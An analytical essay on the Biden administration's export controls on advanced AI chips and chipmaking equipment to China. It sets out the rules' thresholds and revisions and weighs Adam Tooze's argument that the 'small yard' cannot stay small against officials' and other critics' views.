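# Adam Tooze on the Biden administration's chip export controls against China

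## What the United States restricted, and who Adam Tooze is

On 7 October 2022 the United States Department of Commerce introduced export controls that barred companies from selling advanced computer chips, and much of the machinery that makes them, to China without a licence. President Joe Biden's administration widened the controls in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025, and defended them as a narrow measure against China's armed forces. Adam Tooze, an economic historian at Columbia University, has criticised them in columns and newsletter essays.

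Tooze made his name with *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), a history of the Nazi economy in which he argues that Germany's shortage of raw materials and its fear of American industrial power played a large part in Hitler's decisions for war. In *Crashed* (2018), he traced the 2008 financial crisis through European banks' dollar borrowing. He came to the chip controls as a historian of war economies and finance, with no particular background in semiconductors. He writes the newsletter Chartbook and columns for *Foreign Policy* and the *Financial Times*, and his views on the controls are scattered across all three. Some of the newsletter items are mostly a passage by another writer, with a line or two of comment from Tooze.

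### Why a few firms can stop the supply

Training an AI model means repeatedly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Graphics processors, or GPUs, suit this work because they do thousands of multiplications at once. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs that work on the same job and constantly exchange results. The processing power, or compute, that a developer can apply to one model therefore depends largely on how fast each chip calculates and how fast it passes data to the others.

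Few companies can supply such chips. The Californian firm Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, according to a brokerage estimate cited in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Nvidia also owns CUDA, the software most AI programmers use to write for GPUs, so a customer who leaves Nvidia has to replace CUDA too.

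Nvidia designs its chips and pays others, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. The factory uses light to print the circuit pattern onto silicon in layers, a step called lithography. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older type. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. American firms are strong in the steps around lithography, such as depositing thin films, etching them and inspecting the result. The three leading suppliers of chip design software are also based in the United States, though Germany's Siemens owns one of them. CSIS concluded that every advanced chip factory in the world depended on American technology, and often on American engineers on site to keep the machines running. A government that controls one such step can hold up everything after it, so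 people in the industry call these steps chokepoints.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind the rules on 16 September 2022, three weeks before they came out. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a summit on emerging technologies that Washington had to revisit its old aim of keeping a "relative" advantage, which he called a sliding scale and which required staying only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

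Under a sliding scale, the level of chips that China may buy rises whenever American chips improve. The October rules instead used fixed limits, so as the best chips improve, the gap between them and what China may buy grows every year without any further decision.

Sullivan also drew a lesson from Russia. He said the restrictions that followed its invasion of Ukraine had driven it to put dishwasher chips into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could harm adversaries as well as serve as a preventive measure, and could over time weaken their forces on the battlefield. He made that point about Russia, and the part of the speech on keeping a lead did not name China, though nearly all listeners must have understood that the "competitor" was China.

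### The October 2022 controls, part by part

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export licensing, issued the controls in a rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and run autonomous systems, and also to track its own citizens. It aimed to limit China's access to the chips, and China's development of AI, for these uses.

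Yet the rule also covers civilian buyers. The bureau explained this by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and defence industry, which leaves a seller unable to tell where a chip will end up. CSIS gave an example from 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies kept buying the chips, and the university's later supercomputers ran on them.

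Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip reaches that score with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The second was a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, excluding ordinary working memory. CSIS read the second threshold as a way to spare powerful chips that work alone, such as those in games consoles, and catch those built for data centres. Licence applications faced a "presumption of denial", so the requirement worked as a ban.

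**Supercomputers.** Weaker chips, and computers and components containing them, also needed a licence if the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) and is capable of 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion calculations per second) at double precision, or 200 at single precision. About 5,100 of Nvidia's A100 processors would reach the double-precision threshold at the peak rate that Nvidia (2021) gives.

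**Chipmaking.** The bureau added certain manufacturing machines to its control list. It also required a licence for any item under American export jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew that it would help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory of a certain standard. That standard has a separate line for each type of chip:

- for logic chips, a manufacturing generation of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or any transistor that stands up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat;
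- for NAND, the memory that stores data long-term, 128 layers or more;
- for DRAM, a computer's working memory, 18 nanometres or finer.

Officials would treat foreign-owned factories in China more leniently, judging each application on its merits if the owner had its headquarters in the United States or a friendly country. The restrictions on Chinese-owned factories covered technology they already had. SMIC, the country's most advanced maker of logic chips, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. CSIS took this to mean that Washington had moved from keeping China two generations behind to trying to push it below its existing level.

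American citizens, residents and companies now needed a licence to ship, service or help deliver equipment for those same factories, even if American export rules didn't cover the equipment itself. When machines need constant attention from the manufacturer's engineers, losing the engineers can matter as much as losing the next delivery.

**Goods made abroad.** The foreign direct product rule extends American law to some goods made abroad, such as a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sells to a customer in Shanghai. The rule applies if three conditions are met: the chip meets the thresholds; specified American software or technology was used to make the chip, the plant or a major piece of the plant's equipment; and the seller knows that the chip is going to China. Factories use American tools so widely that almost all of them meet the second condition. The bureau wrote one version of the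 rule for advanced chips and another for supercomputers. It extended a third to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, its register of foreign bodies that need special licences. The 28 include seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

The bureau acted alone but promised to replace its controls with joint ones if an international export-control regime agreed on them. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own limits on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

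### The small yard and the high fence

By the following spring Chinese officials were calling the policy a technology blockade. Sullivan answered them on 27 April 2023 at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he said the United States was protecting its foundational technologies "with a small yard and high fence", a phrase that has been associated with the policy ever since. The yard is the set of controlled technologies, and the fence is the strictness of the controls.

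Sullivan described the chip rules as "carefully tailored" and said that they would stay "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance". He said they applied to a few countries bent on challenging the United States militarily. Trade in general would continue, he said, and trade between the United States and China had set a record the year before. He borrowed a distinction from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who favoured "de-risking" (cutting selected dependencies on China) over "decoupling" (breaking off economic ties).

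The September 2022 speech was about how far ahead to stay in a given technology, and the later speech was about how many technologies to treat that way. The two are consistent, because a government can want a very long lead in very few technologies. It still has to define where the restrictions end, which for chips means setting numerical limits.

### How one chip slipped through

Nvidia's June 2021 data sheet for its A100 GPU lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (It also lists a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but the rule counts only the ordinary kind.) Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4 percent over the limit. The A100's link to other GPUs runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second threshold. These close matches suggest that officials set the thresholds with this chip in mind.

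A month after the rule came out, Chinese server makers were advertising the A800, a replacement for Nvidia's A100. In Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022), Nvidia confirmed the new chip and said that it met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. The rule also covers chips that are "programmable" to reach the data rate. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a product guide from the server maker Lenovo, lists link speed as the only difference between the two chips, with 400 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 600 for the A100. Even with another 64 for the connection to the host computer, the A800 stays well below the threshold.

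| | Threshold | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | none | 312 | 312 |
| The same, multiplied by 16 | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Link to other GPUs, gigabytes per second | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Under the October 2022 rule | both | licence needed | no licence |
| Under the October 2023 rule, as data-centre chips | 4,800 alone | licence needed | licence needed |

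Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the slower link was a clear downgrade for a data centre with thousands of chips. But the bureau later judged that chips of this sort could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

So on 17 October 2023 the bureau dropped the link test. A data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that the new rule covered the A800 along with the A100. The change was due to take effect 30 days after publication, but on 23 October officials told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to its data-centre chips at or above 4,800, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls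 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Three days later Lenovo marked the A800 as withdrawn.

### The later updates

With the link test gone, a designer could cut a chip's speed to a score just under 4,800 and sell more of them. To prevent this, the October 2023 rule added a measure called performance density, which is the chip's score divided by the area of its logic circuits in square millimetres. According to CSET, a data-centre chip scoring as little as 1,600 needed a full licence if its density was 5.92 or more, and chips somewhat below that went through a lighter procedure. A chip scoring 4,000 would need a density under 1.6 to escape even the lighter procedure. That would require more than 2,500 square millimetres of logic, around three times the largest single piece that a standard lithography machine can print.

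The link test no longer exempted gaming chips, so the bureau instead asked whether the maker had designed or marketed a chip for data centres. Chips that count as consumer products never need a full licence, but the fastest of them, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, need an expedited one for China.

The rule also extended the chip controls beyond China and Macau to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to stop chips from being sent on to China. The bureau also began to consider where a buyer has its headquarters. CSET gives the example of two companies ordering Nvidia's H100 for a data centre in Saudi Arabia. A subsidiary of the Chinese firm Alibaba would probably be refused, while a subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud would probably be approved. Both could still legally rent the same chips over the internet from a cloud company. A companion rule added more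 equipment to the control list, including some DUV lithography machines.

CSET reported that the administration expected to revise the rules every year. The next large revision, on 2 December 2024, added controls on 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. The bureau also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and wrote new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools, with an exemption for countries such as the Netherlands and Japan.

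Two more rules followed in January 2025, in the administration's last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed the risk that Chinese designers would order restricted chips from foreign factories while hiding what the chips were. Manufacturers now had to presume that a logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer was restricted unless an approved designer or packaging firm vouched for it or other checks cleared it. The other rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, required licences to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for 18 close partners and quotas for most other countries. It also introduced the first controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed AI models. The Trump administration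 announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

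## Why Tooze doubts that the "small yard" can stay small

Tooze published his main objection on 24 April 2023, before most of these revisions, in the *Foreign Policy* column *America Has Dictated Its Economic Peace Terms to China*. He was answering a speech that Janet Yellen, Biden's Treasury secretary, had given four days earlier. Sullivan gave his "small yard" speech three days after the column appeared, so Tooze does not use the phrase, but Yellen had made much the same promise. In her *Remarks on the U.S.–China Economic Relationship* (2023), she said that security measures against China would be "narrowly scoped and targeted to clear objectives", and that officials would try to limit their side effects.

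Commentators interpreted Yellen's speech differently. The Washington Times (2023) reported a call for more engagement with China. In the state-run China Daily, Heng Weili's *Yellen opposes China 'decoupling'* (2023) noted that she opposed a break but kept up an "aggressive approach on various issues". The economist Stephen Roach, in Project Syndicate's *The Economic Costs of America's Conflict with China*, wrote that she had put security ahead of economics, reversing 40 years of policy. Tooze's view was closest to Roach's, but his complaint was more specific. He thought Yellen had told China which kinds of growth the United States would permit.

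### Growth on American terms

Yellen based her argument on American strength. She said many people expected conflict because some Americans feared that their country was in decline and that China would soon overtake it. She called those fears mistaken and concluded that China's growth "need not be incompatible with U.S. economic leadership". Tooze asked what would happen if the United States were not doing so well. He argued that if Washington can accept China's rise because America is ahead, it may stop accepting it once the lead is gone. He acknowledged that Yellen had not said this.

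This is the weakest step in his argument. Yellen had another reason to welcome Chinese growth, which was that a China that "plays by the rules" would buy more American goods and push American firms to improve. That reason doesn't depend on who is ahead. Tooze also presented her denial that Washington wanted to "stifle" China's modernisation as something she inferred from American strength. She actually said it later, in a passage on the purpose of the security measures. (This objection comes from comparing the two texts, not from a published critic.)

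Tooze next turned to who defines security. Yellen said that national security was of "paramount importance" and that the United States would not compromise on it, even at an economic cost. Tooze replied that any official would say so and that "everything depends on the scope of your vision of national security". Yellen's vision included the war in Ukraine, and she warned Chinese companies of severe consequences if they helped Russia evade sanctions. Tooze wrote that she took for granted an American right to define security "at a planetary level", which left China to accept whatever Washington decided it needed.

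The controls cover chips made in the United States and, through the foreign direct product rule, chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The argument that every government decides for itself what it will sell to a possible enemy is a good defense of the controls on American-made chips, but a weaker one when the chips are made in Taiwan.

Yellen had said that the United States would not stand in the way of China's modernisation, but would block whatever it had to for its own security. Tooze argued that both commitments could hold only in a "Goldilocks world", where the technology that matters for security is "incidental to economic and technological modernization more broadly speaking", and that otherwise the promise not to obstruct China's modernisation is hypocrisy.

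From this he concluded that the policy required China to accept a line, drawn in Washington, between "harmless prosperity and historically consequential technological development". He did not think any Chinese government could regard such a line as legitimate in the long run. China was "not Japan or Germany after 1945", he wrote, and had to aim at least for parity with the United States. He added that India saw American leadership in the same way. In his view, Washington had to be willing to negotiate "peaceful change" if it wanted a stable order.

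Tooze did not say what it should offer. He proposed no alternative limit for AI chips and took no view on whether there should be one. Sullivan later complained about such critics. In *Jake Sullivan on the US International Economic Agenda* (2024), a second appearance at Brookings, he said that anyone who rejected the administration's answer had a responsibility to propose another, because "plan beats no plan". Tooze also feared a fight, but Yellen told reporters in *Remarks at a Press Conference in Beijing* in April 2024 that relations were on a stronger footing than a year before. She had an interest in saying so, and Tooze's claim was about the long run, so one calmer year can't settle it.

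### Huawei, chips and universities

Tooze supported his charge that the measures were not narrow with three examples, which he said everyone knew. They vary in accuracy.

Tooze described "massive efforts to hobble" Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, which he called the world leader in 5G. The phrase fairly describes the aim, though the campaign began under Trump, who put the company on the Entity List in 2019. When Tooze wrote, Huawei could still buy some American chips under licence. *Tightening the Noose on Export and Licensing Restrictions* (2024), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG, reports that the Commerce Department did not revoke the licences under which Intel and Qualcomm supplied Huawei with laptop and phone chips until 7 May 2024.

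Tooze's second example, "sanctions against the entire chip supply chain", overstates the range of products that the October 2022 controls covered. The controls affected nearly every stage of production, but mainly at the advanced end. A Chinese carmaker could still buy ordinary chips, and a Chinese factory could still get most American tools for making older ones.

Tooze exaggerated when he wrote that the Entity List included "most major research universities in China". Caltech's *Foreign Universities Sanctioned by the U.S. Government* (2024), a guide for the institute's own researchers, names 12 Chinese universities, a police college and several research institutes. Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan, three of the country's best-known universities, are not among them. Caltech presents its list as a set of examples, so it may omit some, but the guide dates from nine months after the column. The universities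 it names include the National University of Defense Technology and all seven of those often called the "Seven Sons of National Defence" for their ties to the arms industry. Sichuan University and Tianjin University are broader institutions, but on the whole the listed universities seem to be ones that do military research, which fits Yellen's account better than Tooze's.

### Can anyone separate an AI chip from ordinary growth?

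The Goldilocks argument depends on whether the controlled technology is incidental to the rest of the economy, not on those examples. AI chips are a hard case for the administration because the same GPU can train a model that recommends products to shoppers and one that finds targets in satellite images. The October 2022 rule therefore made no exception for civilian buyers.

Some of the people Brookings asked to respond to Sullivan's 2023 speech made this point without mentioning Tooze. Josh Gotbaum, a former assistant secretary of defense, wrote that "the focus isn't narrow and the yard is hardly small", because AI would also go into better electric cars, aircraft and supply systems. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics noted that the controls had hit chips for data centres and autonomous vehicles. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman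 took a similar view of the whole world economy in their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, which describes market exchange as "hopelessly entangled with national security".

Tooze doesn't think trade and security were ever separate. In slides from December 2023, *The return of geoeconomics*, he called the belief that the West had solved the problem of economics and power a fantasy, one that suited "us as incumbents" because it hid the basis of Western power. So he criticizes officials in Washington for talking as if they could keep trade and security apart, but he isn't asking them to go back to doing so.

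Sullivan's main defence was that most trade continued. In April 2023 he pointed to record trade with China in 2022, but the chip controls had been in force for less than three months of that year. In October 2024 he said that American trade with all countries had been well above its 2019 level for two years running. He said only that the data on China still showed a substantial economic relationship.

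Sullivan was talking about the share of trade that the controls stop, while Tooze was talking about how much the controlled goods matter to a country's development, so better figures would not have settled the matter. A product can be a tiny part of trade and still be an input to a great many industries, as AI chips are, so the yard can be small in Sullivan's sense and large in Tooze's.

Still, "incidental" is a matter of degree, and Tooze treated it as all or nothing. Chinese firms could buy weaker chips and legally rent restricted ones from cloud companies abroad. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks China's plans depend less on the best hardware than Washington assumed. In his Asia Society essay *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* (2026), he writes that Beijing wants AI in 90 percent of the economy by 2030 and argues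 that companies can get "good enough" results for this from larger numbers of weaker GPUs.

If Triolo is right, the restricted chips are closer to incidental than Tooze thought. A Chinese weapons laboratory could then also make do with a larger number of weaker chips, and the controls would do less for American security. Both of Yellen's promises can hold only if the best chips matter a great deal to China's army and rather little to its economy, and nobody in the administration explained why that should be so.

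### The military side of the argument

Tooze said very little about the reason for the controls, writing only that America had decided to deny certain technologies to the Chinese military. He did not mention military-civil fusion, which Yellen had cited as a threat, or the Intel chips that had reached a military university through shell companies. He also left out human rights, which Yellen named alongside security as something the United States would not compromise on.

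This gap is serious because his own premise also supports the other side. If civilian and military technology can't be separated, controls on military buyers alone will fail, and a government that wants to keep chips from an army has to restrict civilian buyers too. Neither Yellen nor Sullivan answered Tooze directly, but this reply follows from what the Commerce Department wrote in 2022. On this reasoning the measures are still broad, but they may be broad because the two kinds of technology are hard to separate, not because the administration wants to hold China down.

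Triolo doubts that the difficulty is as great as Washington says. He calls military-civil fusion a vague policy similar to what other countries do, and writes that there is no evidence of any military gaining a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. He also finds no evidence that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, directly supports the government. These are useful checks on loose claims, but the controls were meant to prevent future uses, so the absence of a decisive one by early 2026 is weaker evidence than he suggests. The officials who wrote the rule were also worried about nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which engineers design with supercomputer simulations rather than chatbots.

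### Too large, too small or badly fenced

Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, made the opposite criticism, that the yard was far too small because the danger was never only military. In his reply for Brookings, he wrote that "decoupling is essential". He argued that even if China disarmed tomorrow, American companies could not compete fairly with firms that a state owns or subsidises, and American companies that wanted Chinese customers would bow to the Communist Party.

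Cass and Tooze both think that officials are wrong to treat security as a small, separate part of an otherwise normal economic relationship. Cass concludes that the United States should cut most of its economic ties with China, while Tooze concludes that it should negotiate their terms with China. Bob Davis, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, took a position between theirs. He thought the Chinese charge of a "technology blockade" was hyperbole, but he found the breadth of the administration's ambitions "astonishing" and greater than anything Trump's team had tried.

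There is also a case that the strength of the fence mattered more than the size of the yard. Gotbaum pointed out that Russia was still getting chips despite sanctions, and that the United States could stop such diversion only with other countries' help. Nvidia's A800 is a stronger example, because it could be bought legally for about a year.

Closing gaps in the controls tends to widen their scope. When the Bureau of Industry and Security closed the A800 gap, it also extended the controls to slower chips and dozens more countries. The Entity List grew as well, from a base of about 600 Chinese entries in August 2022, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The bureau's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) added 28 Chinese organisations seven weeks before Tooze's column, and by May 2024 MUFG counted 714. MUFG attributed 319 of them to Biden and 305 to Trump. In October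 2024 Sullivan said that "the yard is small and we're not looking to expand it needlessly", but the bureau's December rules expanded it again less than six weeks later.

The yard can also grow even if the rules don't change, because a fixed threshold covers more ordinary products as the industry advances. Triolo points out that the controls treated 16- and 14-nanometre logic chips as advanced when leading factories were already making 7- and 5-nanometre chips. This is probably the best technical argument for Tooze's conclusion, though his column doesn't discuss thresholds.

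### Singh and the question of who decides

Tooze discussed the "small yard" by name in early 2024, in a *Financial Times* column that the website New Kontinent reposted. The column was about Daleep Singh, an architect of the 2022 sanctions on Russia who was about to return to the White House as deputy national security adviser for international economics. On 22 February, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had published Singh's essay *Forging a positive vision of economic statecraft*. The column probably appeared between then and 5 March, when the Atlantic Council noted that the *Financial Times* had featured Singh's doctrine.

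Tooze credited Biden's team with seeing, in the spring of 2023, that relations with China had become dangerous and that it needed to pull back. The "small yard" formula was part of that effort. But he wrote that what it means in practice "depends on how Washington defines its prerogatives", which is also his second point in the Yellen column.

Singh wanted officials to limit collateral damage and to offer other countries rewards as well as threats. War on the Rocks' *Operationalizing a Doctrine for U.S. Economic Statecraft* described his essay as an attempt to lay down "principles, rules, and a code of conduct". Tooze called the proposals "sensible and humane" but thought they hid the contradiction in the United States defending a rules-based order with "unruly self-interested interventions". He also saw a difference between generations. Yellen, a veteran of the 1990s, imagined an open world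 economy beyond a narrow security perimeter. Singh and Sullivan, in his view, only paid lip service to that idea, because they blamed globalisation for hurting the American middle class and helping China to rise.

Tooze was most troubled by a passage in which Singh urged the United States to draw non-aligned countries into its orbit and so "gradually isolate China before any conflict unfolds". He concluded that this made a future war the final measure of American strategy, and the quotation supports him at least in part. He was less fair about Singh's warning to colleagues that there was no "obvious knockout blow" against China without severe collateral damage. Tooze ended up describing officials who "muse openly about imperial orbits and 'knockout' blows", although "imperial" is his own word and Singh mentioned a knockout as a caution. Singh repeated the caution in office, saying in the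 White House's *Remarks on U.S. Principles of Economic Statecraft* (2025) that unconstrained use of restrictive tools gave other countries more reason to protect themselves against American economic power.

The administration answered the question of prerogatives most fully when Sullivan listed at least four questions that officials asked before imposing a control. Is the technology likely to become foundational to national security? Where is the United States ahead, and where is it behind and open to coercion? Could rivals quickly find a substitute? How broad a coalition could Washington build? Most of these questions are about whether a control is likely to work. The last gives allies some influence, but China has none. No question on the list is about how much civilian activity a control would prevent in China, though Sullivan told a questioner that officials also looked at trade-offs.

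A different administration can answer the same questions differently. In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a far more powerful chip than the A100 that Biden's officials had blocked. But according to Triolo, the Commerce Department had still not approved any exports as of late February 2026 because of the conditions it had attached.

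## Economic warfare, retaliation and the pressure on allies

Within weeks of the October 2022 controls, other commentators were calling them a war. Edward Luce of the *Financial Times* wrote that "a superpower declared war on a great power and nobody noticed", a line repeated in The Strategist's *The new era of decoupling, deglobalisation and economic war* (2022). His colleague Martin Wolf called the controls "an act of economic warfare", a phrase that appears in New Left Review's *Circuits of War*. The economist Noah Smith titled a post in his newsletter, Noahpinion, *Biden declares economic war on the Chinese semiconductor industry*. The legal scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) wrote that the United States had "dropped an economic bomb on China".

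Tooze's own terms were slightly milder than "economic warfare". He wrote of an "economic campaign of containment" in July 2023 and of a "multipronged economic campaign against China" in early 2024. In between, Tooze (2023), in *Chip wars, deglobalization, a maverick economist & Russia reorienting*, described America as "playing aggressive defense". "Economic warfare" is therefore best read as a summary of his view rather than a quotation. He came closest to the phrase in TNI's *A fractured world*, a 2025 conversation with the sociologist Walden Bello, where he likened the American campaign against Huawei to a "surgical strike (rather like drone warfare)". That remark concerned one company, and Trump had started the campaign against it.

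Whether the chip controls count as economic warfare depends on the definition. The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2025) applies the term to any use of sanctions, export controls or tariffs against foreign governments, companies or people in place of military force. The chip controls easily qualify, but so would a tariff on Canadian timber. Wolf had a narrower meaning in mind. He thought the aim was "clearly to slow China's economic development", a claim about intent that Yellen had denied.

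Tooze is more careful than Wolf on this point in his October 2023 note. He wrote that America wanted to cut China off from foreign technology and stop it from "developing its own", which is a fair account of controls that cover both chips and the machines for making them. But he introduced this by saying that AI systems were crucial to surveillance, supercomputers and hypersonic missiles, the military case he had mostly left out of his column on Yellen. A government can hold back a rival's industry for military reasons, and "aggressive defense" describes that rather well. There is strong evidence of an attack on China's advanced chip industry but much weaker evidence of an attack on its whole economy, since most trade carried on.

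### Managed tension

Tooze gave his fullest account of the conflict in *Not de-escalation, or economic peace, but managed tension* (Chartbook 225, 2023), when Yellen visited Beijing in July 2023. He welcomed the visit but refused to call it a de-escalation. The two governments were talking again. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, had met Xi Jinping in June, four months after cancelling a trip because a Chinese balloon had drifted across the United States. But neither government was withdrawing its measures or moving towards a wider settlement. Tooze thought both now saw tension as inevitable and wanted to keep it under control.

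Tooze called the relationship between the US and China a "dangerous and open-ended sparring match". Each side probes the other with blows "serious enough to force a reaction", and threatens more. As old inhibitions weaken, steps that once seemed out of the question become possible. Diplomacy lets the two governments test each other's reactions with less risk of an accident, but it doesn't stop the exchange of blows. Tooze saw "no obvious landing place", though he thought managing the tension was better than not managing it.

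Tooze also wrote that neither side was looking for a knockout punch. Almost his only argument for this was that Washington had tried to signal that its campaign would stay within certain sectors, technologies and firms. A study of Biden's policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, gives a fuller explanation. Biden's team thought victory would come only with catastrophic consequences, so it aimed for "competitive coexistence". Singh's warning in 2024 that there was no obvious knockout blow is consistent with this. Tooze criticized Singh for mentioning such a blow, although he himself had written seven months earlier that neither side wanted one.

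The Carnegie Endowment credits the diplomacy with more than Tooze expected, including renewed military contacts and Chinese help against the fentanyl trade. It also reports that Biden's diplomats wanted to persuade Beijing to accept strategic competition as the right description of the relationship. That is close to what Tooze thought they were doing, but he doubted that China would accept the terms.

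Tooze had warned that Washington was considering a ban on investment in some Chinese sectors, which he called an open secret. Biden signed an order soon afterwards, on 9 August 2023. IGCC's *Putting the Biden Administration's New Economic Statecraft in Context* explains that the order required American firms to disclose some investments and prohibited others. Tooze noted that the venture capital firm Sequoia had decided to split itself up even though no ban yet existed.

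### China's countermeasures

In May 2023 China acted directly against an American chipmaker for the first time, telling operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, which makes memory chips. On 3 July it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, would need licences from 1 August. China refines nearly all the world's new gallium and more than half its germanium. It recorded no exports of either metal that August, but shipments resumed later as it granted licences.

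Tooze presented China's limits as a sequel to "rounds of US sanctions on chip producers". He didn't mention that the Dutch government had published its own restrictions on ASML three days earlier, which may have been a more immediate trigger. Later Chinese measures followed foreign ones just as closely.

| Foreign measure | Chinese measure | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography rule, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July | 3 |
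| US chip update, 17 October 2023 | Licences for some graphite, 20 October | 3 |
| US chip and equipment update, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, 3 December | 1 |
| Trump's global tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April | 2 |
| US extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries, 29 September 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls, 9 October | 10 |

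Timing alone doesn't prove that one measure caused another. Export bans take time to draft, so Beijing had probably prepared some of these steps in advance and waited for an occasion to use them. The measures also became more targeted. In 2023 Chinese officials said that their metals controls were not aimed at any country, but the ban of December 2024 named the United States.

China's October 2025 rules borrowed from the American foreign direct product rule. Farrell and Newman's *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* quotes Kevin Wolf, a former head of American export controls, as saying that the American rule reached every such chip "on the planet". Under China's rules, foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export some goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. Chinese officials would also review individually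 any sale of rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, a threshold close to the one Washington set in 2022.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and each government then suspended its newest rules for a year. This largely fits Tooze's image of a sparring match, since the two sides exchanged heavy blows and then paused without settling much. But he gave the metals only one sentence in 2023, and they turned out to matter a great deal. Biden's chip policy also does not explain the whole sequence, because Trump's tariffs prompted the first rare-earth licences.

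### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The United States could not keep chipmaking machines from China by itself. After the Trump administration began pressing the Netherlands, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered one there.

DUV machines were harder to agree on because ASML already sold many of them to China. The most capable kind, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. By exposing the same layer several times, a factory can use them to make chips that would be easier to produce with EUV. *Challenges to Chokepoints* dates the American and Dutch negotiations over these machines to 2022–2024. They moved in stages:

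- In January 2023 Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding with Washington, whose terms the three governments did not publish.
- Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July 2023, without naming China.
- The Netherlands required licences for ASML's newer immersion machines from September 2023.
- In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, when they were going to advanced Chinese factories.
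- Around the turn of 2024 the Dutch government withdrew part of a licence under which ASML had been shipping newer machines.
- In September 2024 it took over the licensing of the two older models from Washington.

The United States had leverage because ASML's machines contain American parts, and Washington could threaten to extend the foreign direct product rule to them. But American chipmakers cannot do without ASML, which gave the Dutch leverage too. Manufacturers use the company's machines to make roughly 90 percent of the world's semiconductors, according to *Tech War 2.0* (2025), a brief from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). Japan is strong in less well-known steps of chipmaking. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts its share of the market for advanced photomasks, the patterned plates that lithography machines project onto silicon,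 at 53 percent. Two Japanese firms also have 84 percent of the market for one class of furnace-like deposition tools.

*Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that researchers had not tested how far middle powers can use such positions. Judging by the dates, the Dutch gained time and kept control of their own licensing, but they didn't avoid the restrictions. Pressure wasn't their only reason to act, since their intelligence services had already named China as the greatest threat to Dutch economic security.

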